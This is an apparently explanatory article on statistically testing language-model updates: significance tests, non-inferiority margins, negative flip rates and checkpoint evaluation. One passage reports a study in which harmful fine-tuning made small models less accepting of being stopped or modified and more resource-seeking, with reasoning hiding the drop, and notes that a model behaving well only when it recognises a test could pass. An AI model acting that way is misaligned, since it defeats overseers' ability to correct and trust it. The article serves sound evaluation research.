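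The developer has to estimate d from earlier comparisons. Part of d is real change, and part is random variation in a model's answers to the same question. Collecting several answers per question can reduce the random part. Miller gives a fuller formula that separates the two. In his example of a 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He generally recommends that a new test have at least 1,000 questions.

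Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes a large number of replies. Kaplan calculates that telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

### Many suites at once

Developers usually run many test suites on a release candidate. If they run 50 independent suites and test each at the 5% level, a version exactly as good as its baseline will produce 2.5 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. About half of the false alarms will look like improvements, which the developer may be tempted to announce.

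Real comparisons are rarely independent, which somewhat lowers the chance of a false alarm when there are several of them. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six comparisons between them produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests.

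The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation it brought the false-alarm rate down to 4%. With 50 suites, each test has to reach a p-value of 0.001, which means a difference of 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. This stricter threshold makes real drops harder to detect. Detecting a one-point drop 80% of the time takes about 17,000 items instead of 7,840. In the 1,000-item suite, the test would detect a true drop of 2.8 points only 31% of the time, and the example's p-value of 0.046 would not be significant.

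*Holm's procedure* gives the same protection against false alarms as the Bonferroni correction and is slightly more sensitive. For 50 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is looser and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

These corrections change which differences count as significant. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Chandrahas examined published scores of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. He had only the overall scores and could not pair the models' answers to each question.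 A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

A release check, however, calls for a different trade-off from a leaderboard, because a false alarm before release requires a rerun, while a missed regression reaches users. Instead of setting a very strict threshold, a developer can test every suite at the 5% significance level and then retest the flagged ones on fresh items. With 50 suites, this reduces the expected number of false alarms from 2.5 to about 0.125. But a real drop that each round has an 80% chance of catching will be detected in both rounds only 64% of the time, unless the second round uses more items.

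### "No drop detected" and "no large drop"

Failing to find a significant drop is weak evidence that there isn't one. If the example had only 100 items, with 6 lost and 4 gained, the drop would still be 2 points, but McNemar's statistic would be only 0.4 and the p-value 0.53. A gate that blocks only significant drops would pass this version. With a short enough suite it would pass almost any version, which gives a hurried team a reason to test less.

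A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new version. The developer decides in advance on a margin M, the largest drop it is willing to accept, and the version passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version that is worse by the whole margin, the condition is

measured drop + 1.645 × SE < M

For the 1,000-item suite the left side is 2.0 + 1.645 × 1.0, or 3.6 points, so the new version passes with a margin of 4 points and fails with a margin of 3. A smaller suite now makes it harder to pass. For the 100-item suite the left side is 7.2 points, and the version fails with either margin.

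A test of whether the new version is worse can give a different answer from a test of whether it is good enough to release. With 1,000 items and a margin of 4 points, the new version is significantly worse than the old one but still good enough. With 100 items, it is not significantly worse, but there is too little data to tell whether it is good enough. A release decision needs the second test, because releasing a model means accepting the risk of any loss the tests did not rule out.

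If the two versions are equally good, a test needs about 6.18 d / M² items to have an 80% chance of passing the new one, where d is the share of items whose result changes between versions and M is the margin. When 10% of items change, that is about 6,200 items for a margin of one point and 1,550 for two. If the new version is worse by half the margin, the number quadruples. Requiring many suites to pass also makes it more likely that a good version is rejected. An equally good version with an 80% chance of passing each of 50 independent suites would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of passing them all. Strict margins therefore suit a few important suites with many items, while the others can serve as warnings.

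The margin, meaning the largest drop in score the developer will accept, depends on how serious a loss would be, so it cannot be calculated from statistics alone. The developer has to choose it before seeing the results, because it is easy to justify a margin of 4 points after seeing a drop of 3.6.

### Testing the test

Kaplan's study applies most of these ideas to changes in a model's disposition, his term for its stable tendency to refuse dangerous requests, accept human control and so on. He compares the approach to calibrating a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight.

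Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before replying unless this is switched off, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. He used three sets of prompts. The first tested whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed, and the second whether it would accept being stopped or modified. These two sets had 30 questions each, with every question in six paraphrases. The third contained 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate model classified each reply as aligned or not. Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, so that paraphrases did not count as independent evidence.

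Kaplan chose the first two sets after a preliminary run on seven dimensions. In that run, harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the score for self-interest by about 18. The average alone would have missed this change, but the largest of seven drops could also have been due to chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions and measured again, and found a drop of 12 points.

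The *null test* compares a model with itself. Each of 40 model versions answered every self-interest question twice, and the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance, so the intervals were about the right width. Without this check, a developer could mistake a 3-point drop for a regression.

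Kaplan introduced known amounts of bad training data by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each result with that of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning changes a model even when the data are harmless. Correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

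The smallest shift the test could detect depended on the model. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers varied little and the test could detect a shift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, and for Llama, the smallest detectable shift was about 6.5 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The classifier contributed 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness most of the rest, so more questions would have helped far more than a better classifier. This is consistent with Messing, who measured how much scores change when the judge changes, because Kaplan used the same classifier throughout.

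With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected by the harmful training until it made up 90% of the data, but the same weights became steadily worse when tested with reasoning off.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
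| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At a dose of 75%, a non-inferiority test with reasoning on would have passed the model comfortably, since the data excluded a drop of more than 3 points. That result was correct with reasoning on but off by a factor of ten with reasoning off. At a dose of 25% with reasoning off, the drop of 4.7 points was not significant, but the interval extended to 9.2, so the test neither found a regression nor ruled one out.

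About 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop at the 75% dose from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to hide part of the drop, though Kaplan is less sure of this. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model wasn't planning to misbehave and then covering it up. One possible explanation for the smaller drop is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to influence the answer again. Kaplan suggests repeating the fine-tuning with reasoning included, which would test the first explanation.

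A safety result applies only to the reasoning setting used in the test. Customers often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a suite run only at the default setting would not reveal a drop in safety at the settings they use. OpenAI's practice of running its safety tests at the lowest available reasoning effort is therefore a sensible precaution.

Kaplan tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and caused the changes on purpose, so nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much in a frontier model after an ordinary update. He did only one training run for most doses. He measured the reasoning-on results on different servers, and scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between them, about the smallest shift he could detect. He also calculated the bounds on "no change" after seeing the data. The questions scored 6 out of 7 on a scale of how test-like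 they seemed. Answers to the more test-like questions did not drift any less than the others, but a model that deliberately behaved well when it recognized a test could have passed them all.

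## Failures on single items behind an unchanged average

Behind the two-point drop in the 1,000-item example are 60 negative flips. The *negative flip rate* is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version loses:

P(new wrong | old right) = 60 / 800 = 7.5%

Some researchers divide by all the items instead, which gives 60 / 1,000, or 6.0%. The change in the average depends only on the difference between losses and gains, so 300 losses and 280 gains would also have lowered the score by two points.

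Suppose a company uses the model to sort 1,000 invoices into tax categories. The old version gets 200 wrong, all of kinds that the staff have learned to check by hand. The new version gets 220 wrong, including 60 that nobody checks. It also gets 40 of the original 200 right, but this saves no work because the staff still check them. The total number of errors rises by 20, while the number that nobody catches rises from 0 to 60.

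*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes new failures on items the old version got right as damage to the user's mental model of what the system can do. It also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

### Why new versions lose old answers

Researchers at Amazon first measured negative flips in image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but on 10.4% of the photographs one copy was right and the other wrong. Switching from one to the other would therefore turn about 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong. Training can produce many sets of weights with the same average error, and ordinary training does not favour those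 that keep the old model's correct answers.

Yan and colleagues also suggest comparing the flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. In the 1,000-item example, the new version would then miss 22% of the 800 items the old version got right, or 176. It missed 60, which is 34% of 176. For two training runs of a small image network, the same ratio was 30%.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in language, using BERT, an early model that companies adapted to classify text. When only the random seed changed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of all items on four tests went from right to wrong. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy at spotting duplicate questions by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of items went from right to wrong. The losses could also be concentrated in one type of item. In one set of 500 sentence pairs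 that tested active and passive wording, the old model was almost always right and the larger one failed 90%. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) found that up to three in ten of a new model's errors were on items that the old model had answered correctly. In the 1,000-item example, the share is 60 of 220, or 27%.

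### Separating real losses from sampling noise

These classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, but a chatbot usually doesn't. Suppose an unchanged model has an even chance of answering correctly on 100 of the 1,000 questions in a test. If a developer runs the test twice, about 25 of the 100 answers will go from right to wrong and another 25 from wrong to right. A flip rate based on one answer per question counts the first 25 as regressions. It also misses many real declines. If the success rate on a question falls from 90% to 60%, a single answer from each version shows a negative flip only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

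As with flaky tests, the remedy is to compare success rates over repeated answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, does this with the *Reliable Change Index*, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error:

RCI = (new success rate − old success rate) / S_diff

S_diff is the typical size of a difference that noise alone would produce. Cacioli estimates it by splitting each question's answers into two halves and measuring how well the halves agree. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

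Cacioli tested two updates of small open models, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3, on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Each model answered every question ten times. The average rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but Llama did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and Qwen on 12.7%. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. Cacioli also compared one answer per question from each Llama version at temperature zero. This comparison missed 42% of the reliably changed questions, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise.

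The index probably mistakes some noise for change. It applies one S_diff to every question, and for Llama it counts a difference of two correct answers in ten as "reliable". But if an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about 50% of the time. The difference would have to reach five to be significant at the 5% level. Cacioli considers the single S_diff conservative because setting it separately by difficulty flagged even more changes, but the problem remains for questions that a model gets right about half the time.

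Cacioli's check against chance is also weaker than it looks. He shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and compared the results with the real counts. Qwen's 254 deteriorations were within the range that shuffling produced. For Llama, the paper reports two totals of reliably changed questions, 426 and 591, and only the larger passes the check. The smaller total consists of about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the threshold of 229.

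A developer can still use single-answer flips safely by treating them as possible regressions, asking both versions those questions again, perhaps 20 times each, and testing each question separately on the new answers alone. Questions that a customer depends on should be asked repeatedly from the start, since a single answer can hide a decline.

### Predicting which answers will be lost

If a developer could tell which requests a new version was likely to get wrong, it could send them to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that would identify such requests in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP), with one answer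 per question at temperature zero. The table shows the negative flip rate on three of the tests, with the change in average score in brackets.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K (school maths) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
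| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Llama's average on MMLU-Pro barely changed between versions, but the new version got 277 of the old version's 951 right answers wrong. Some of those 277 were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without reasoning and the older ones got only about a third of the questions right. The losses on MMLU-Pro were concentrated among answers in which the old model had little confidence, a pattern that was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

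Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of warning sign. Some use one version alone, such as the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much less probability the old model gives the new model's answer than the new model does. Since a sign may only repeat information already in the confidence score, they ran an *added-value test*. They trained a simple statistical predictor of flips on the new model's confidence, added one more sign, and checked whether AUROC improved on held-out questions. AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that did not flip, and guessing gives 0.5.

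Confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and few other signs added anything. Comparing the versions' probabilities clearly helped in three of the five updates on MATH and in four on MBPP. The likely reason, which Sheng and Lu offer only as a hypothesis, is that a multiple-choice answer is one decision, while an error in any line can make a fluent program fail. On HumanEval, confidence scored 0.42 for the Gemma update, worse than guessing, though each update had only 10 to 17 flips on that test. No sign worked best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

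The scores above also depend on knowing which questions the old model got right. This information isn't available in a live service, and without it the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

### Losses that a right-or-wrong score misses

An answer can get worse and still count as correct. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, built a tool that compares two models' Python code on three aspects. Unit tests check whether the program works, code-analysis tools look for faults such as undefined names and duplicated passages, and a profiler measures performance. They applied it to fine-tuned, merged and newly released models on two programming benchmarks:

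- Fine-tuning on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%.
- Merging a coding model's weights with those of a general-purpose model made correctness worse by up to 18%.
- GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5-turbo at importing or declaring what its code needed.
- Code from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini was up to 80% worse than GPT-4o's on execution time.

These are worst cases, so they are more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating what a typical update loses. Readability and ease of maintenance changed little. The trade can also go the other way. Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RobuNFR* that a newer version of GPT-4o wrote faster code that was less often correct.

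A new version can also classify a text correctly, as the old one did, but be more easily thrown off by small edits to it. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that makes edits whose effect on a classifier's answer should be known. Extra spaces or a typing error should not change the answer, while inserting "not" may reverse it. The tool keeps only the texts that both versions classify correctly, and compares how often each version still behaves as expected after the edit. A large enough drop can block the release.

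Hossain and colleagues tested three successive updates of a BERT classifier: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate it) and quantization (storing its weights less precisely). In 81 comparisons, Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved edits to the text that should not have changed the answer, and only one came from quantization. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. This drop may overstate what users would lose, because the old model's accuracy was low and a poor classifier that favours one answer regardless of the text passes this kind of check easily.

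### What the remedies cost

A developer can train the new version to agree with the old one. Yan and colleagues did this by penalising the new image classifier for departing from the old one's output, with six times the weight on images that the old one got right. When both versions had the same design, flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images and the error rate barely changed. When the new version was a larger network, flips fell from 4.9% to 2.9%, but the error rate rose from 25.9% to 26.5%, so the new version lost some of its improvement. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced flips further but took 16 times as much computation.

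Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They train an adapter, a small set of added weights, for the new model. Where the adapted model predicts the right next word, training pulls it towards the new version, and elsewhere towards the old one. Developers need both versions only during training. When the researchers moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, flips on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of all items. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapter combined knowledge from both versions.

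The method helps little when the old version is much weaker. When the old model solved only 3.4% of its maths problems, the method reduced flips by 2% and lowered accuracy by three points. It may also pass on the old model's biases, though Echterhoff and colleagues did not test this. A business that can use a model only through an API can't apply the method to the provider's weights.

Another remedy is to keep the old version running and send it the riskiest questions. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending 10% of the questions to the old model. The best warning sign in each case caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. But the old model also gets questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, and only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signs after seeing the results. The service has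 to pay for two models, and signs that compare versions require running both on every request and using internal probabilities that closed models don't fully provide.

The simplest remedy for a customer is to *pin* a version, which means requesting the same dated model until the provider retires it. The customer misses every improvement in the meantime, and the eventual switch may span several updates. Yan and colleagues wrote that companies rarely updated their classifiers because doing so risked breaking the systems built around them.

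### When flips are worth accepting

Flips are acceptable when the gains are worth more than the losses. An update that gains 60 right answers and loses 40 is worthwhile as long as losing a right answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as gaining one does good. A programmer who tests everything the model writes may value the two about equally. For the company with the invoices, the gains are worth nothing at first and the losses go straight into its tax return. That changes once the staff learn the new version's mistakes and move their checks, so it may make sense to pin the old version for a few weeks and check the new one on past invoices before switching.

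The size of the improvement also matters. Gemma 2 lost 32 of its predecessor's 657 right answers on school maths but scored 35.6 points higher, and few users would refuse that update. Llama 3.1 lost 277 right answers on MMLU-Pro without raising its average. Losses spread over questions that the old version answered by luck matter less than the same number concentrated in one subject, as with Llama's losses in physics, where they mostly affect one group of users. No number of extra maths answers makes up for a model that starts helping with a dangerous request it used to refuse, so developers need to check such items one by one.

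## Testing checkpoints during training to steer development

Developers who test checkpoints during training can still change the model, while those comparing two finished versions can only accept or reject the new one. Most public accounts of checkpoint testing come from developers of open models, who publish more of their methods. Two of them are the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that makes the Olmo models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and trains small ones.

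### What the tests decide

The most expensive decision is whether to continue a run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company had to restart after the first trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem in scaling up. The restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU hours, a sixth as many as the main run. Developers can also make continuing a run conditional on safety tests.

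Developers also use tests to choose training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team mixed the training texts for Ai2's models of that name. They trained many tiny models, about five times as many as there were kinds of text, each on a different mixture. For each test, they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. For web text, a larger model trained on the chosen mixture scored higher on average than one trained on the natural mixture, though slightly lower on 13 of 54 tests. When the team chose tests that emphasised maths or programming, the method produced mixtures that favoured those skills, so a developer's choice of tests at this stage influences what the model becomes good at.

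Later in training, Ai2 adds smaller, carefully selected datasets. To test one, Ettinger and colleagues briefly train a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text. They compare the result with the same checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, because more training of any kind may raise scores. Datasets that pass go into a full-length trial with all the other candidates, since data that help separately may not help together.

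### Why an unfinished model needs different tests

A base model may respond to a question with another question. Hugging Face distinguishes three ways of testing base models. For example, a test might ask "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", with the options oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and helium.

- In the *multiple-choice format*, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the harness checks whether the model gives the highest probability to "C".
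- In the *cloze format*, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities of the answers themselves. Long answers tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so the harness adjusts for length.
- In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer, often after a few worked examples that show it the pattern to continue.

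Models do badly on multiple-choice questions with lettered options early in training, so Hugging Face used the cloze format for small trials and added multiple choice in the main run. Free generation was too hard for short trials and became the main format only after post-training.

Many tests can't measure progress until a model has trained for a long time. Small models often stay near 25% on four-option tests, the score expected from guessing. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, which describes a competition run by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, reports that most science tests fail to distinguish between models during the first few hundred billion tokens of training. Developers make some of their most important decisions in that period. Scores on some tests are still near the minimum when pre-training ends. For example, the finished Olmo 3 base model with 32 billion weights solved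 only 2.0% of one set of programming problems.

A probability can improve long before the model gets an answer right. *Bits per byte* measures this:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower bits per byte are better. A byte is one ordinary letter or space, so "carbon dioxide" is 14 bytes. If one checkpoint gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, it scores 10 bits / 14 bytes, or 0.71 bits per byte. If a later checkpoint gives it 1 in 128, it scores 7 / 14, or 0.50. Both would probably get the answer wrong if asked to write it, but the later one is eight times as likely to get it right.

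The *training loss*, the model's error in predicting its training text, is already computed during training and is enough for many decisions about the model's design. However, it is a poor guide for choosing training data. Hugging Face notes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next word is easier to predict, although the resulting model is not necessarily more capable.

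### Choosing tests that give a usable signal

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a measure of how useful a test is for such decisions:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across different models

noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the range of scores across models divided by the standard deviation of one model's scores across its last checkpoints. Suppose 25 models score between 40% and 50%, and one model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ratio is 10 / 0.5, or 20. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points it would be 4, and the order of two models 2 points apart could depend on which checkpoint the developer tested.

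To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio matters, Heineman and colleagues used models of seven sizes, with each size trained on 25 collections of text. They measured *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs of collections that a small model and a large one rank in the same order. Guessing would give 50%. The ratio predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone.

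The table compares each test's usual score, such as the share of correct answers, with bits per byte. Results from models with 150 million weights predict how models with 1 billion weights rank.

| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
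| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

With the usual score, choosing data by a small model's results on MATH was no better than tossing a coin. Switching to bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the tests. However, decision accuracy is calculated with the same kind of score for small and large models. The 90% decision accuracy on MATH therefore means that the small models' results predicted which large models would assign more probability to the right answers. The developer still has to check which large models solve more problems.

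Hugging Face scored SocialIQA by accuracy and dropped it from its suite as too noisy. The table suggests that much of the noise comes from that scoring method, so a developer could try bits per byte before dropping the questions.

A smaller test can be better than a larger one. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the top 16 had a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test. They suspected that the noisy subjects contained more wrong answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with the most errors, 10 were among the 20 noisiest, but about 7 would be expected by chance, so the evidence is weak.

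Ettinger and colleagues used the method to build OlmoBaseEval, a suite of 43 tests. An "easy" part uses bits per byte for small trial models, and a "main" part uses ordinary scores for large ones. They measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier Olmo model, then replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full set wherever one was available. Hugging Face kept samples of 1,000 for speed. Ettinger and colleagues also removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models swung between favouring yes and favouring no. Databricks, a data and AI company, instead kept noisy maths tests and MMLU when it revised its suite, because it wanted to improve at those tasks.

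OlmoBaseEval groups tests that rank models similarly and averages each group, which reduces noise but can hide a regression. Between the 32-billion-weight base models of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the average for multiple-choice science fell only from 75.3 to 74.5. In that group, the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 62.2 to 53.8, while the score on MMLU's science subjects rose from 64.7 to 70.8.

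### Matching the questions to the model

A model gets nearly every hard question wrong early in training and nearly every easy one right late in training, so neither result helps measure its progress. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from computerised exams, in which each answer determines the next question.

They first used the results of 102 other models to estimate two numbers for every question: its difficulty b, and its discrimination a, meaning how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A model of ability θ then has the following chance of answering correctly:

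p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information that a question gives about the model's ability is

I = a² p (1 − p)

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when its difficulty equals that ability. If the question's discrimination, a, is 1 and its difficulty matches the model's ability, the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.5 and the information, I, is 0.25. If the model is 3 units too strong for the question, p is 0.95 and I is 0.045, so the developer would need five or six of these easier questions to learn as much. After every answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability and picks the remaining question that gives the most information.

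Hofmann and colleagues tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six open models on six benchmarks, and compared their method with accuracy on randomly chosen questions. In the table, *variation* is the total movement of the score up and down during training, divided by its net change, so a steady climb gives about 1. *Rank distance* is the gap between a model's predicted rank and its rank on a second test of the same skill. Lower is better for both.

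| Questions per test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation, random questions | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Variation, adaptive questions | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Rank distance, random questions | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank distance, adaptive questions | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions gave better results than 500 random ones. Estimating ability from 500 random questions was no steadier than counting right answers, so most of the gain in steadiness came from choosing the questions. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, which do a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones. The sets of 100 questions it chose from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets. On HellaSwag, the accuracy of Ai2's OLMo2-7B stopped rising in the last 30% of training, while its estimated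 ability kept rising.

The difficulty estimates need regular updates. The method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models could answer, so it can't measure how far a stronger model has advanced. Two checkpoints may also answer different questions, so the developer can't count negative flips or use a paired comparison. The method therefore suits monitoring a run better than comparing a release candidate with its baseline.

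### Choosing a checkpoint in post-training

Scores move between neighbouring checkpoints even when the model is no longer improving. In the runs that Heineman and colleagues studied, scores on ARC Challenge, a science test, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion weights.

Post-training adds another difficulty, because training that improves one skill can damage another. Kaplan's fine-tuning on correct medical advice, for example, made Llama refuse far fewer harmful requests. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 200 steps and tests three skills with 500 items each:

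| Step | Maths | Following instructions | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 1,200 | 74% | 81% | 97% |
| 1,400 | 71% | 85% | 93% |
| 1,600 | 72% | 84% | 96% |
| 1,800 | 73% | 83% | 96% |

The model's maths performance has hardly changed, although the 4-point rise at step 1,200 looks like an improvement. Each maths score has a standard error of about 2 points, and averaging each middle checkpoint with its two neighbours gives 71.7%, 72.3% and 72.0%. The developer also has to look beyond maths, at the harmful requests that the model stopped refusing at step 1,400.

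Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints is the right way to judge the run, for example when deciding whether to continue it or which of two settings is better. But the average doesn't identify which checkpoint to release, because a spike may come from a checkpoint that really is better than its neighbours. The developer can check by retesting the highest-scoring few on fresh items. Reusing the original items would favour checkpoints that scored well by chance.

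Heineman and colleagues found that averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the mean of all 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. On single tests the gain was usually under a point, and accuracy fell slightly on a few. At almost every step of training, a running average of the scores so far also predicted the final order of models better than the latest score did.

A developer can also average the weights of several checkpoints to produce a new model. Ettinger and colleagues did this to monitor their largest run, a model with 32 billion weights. In the middle of pre-training, a model's quality depends heavily on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each step moves the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, they could lower the rate to zero at intervals and test the result. This took too much compute at 32 billion, so they averaged four checkpoints saved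 1,000 steps apart. A developer who wants to release an averaged model has to test it as a new candidate, because merging can cause its own regressions, as Abbassi and colleagues found with coding models.

### How well early scores predict the finished model

Early scores predict some results much better than others. Heineman and colleagues used smaller models to forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion weights. Their forecasts were off by 0.3% on HellaSwag but by 8.4% on ARC Challenge, even when scored in bits per byte. Forecasts can't be more precise than the score they predict, which varies between checkpoints.

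The best evidence for this practice comes from tests that developers set aside. Ettinger and colleagues worked out the Olmo 3 recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-weight model. They ran four held-out tests only after release. Compared with OLMo 2, the large model gained 8.0 points on the maths tests that had guided development and 7.6 on the held-out maths test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports that gains on development tests largely carried over to unseen ones. But Olmo 3's lead over Marin, an open model of the same size from Stanford, was 12.6 points on the development maths tests and only 2.9 on the held-out one. The tests differ in difficulty, so the two leads are only roughly comparable, but part of the larger lead may reflect choices that suited the development tests.

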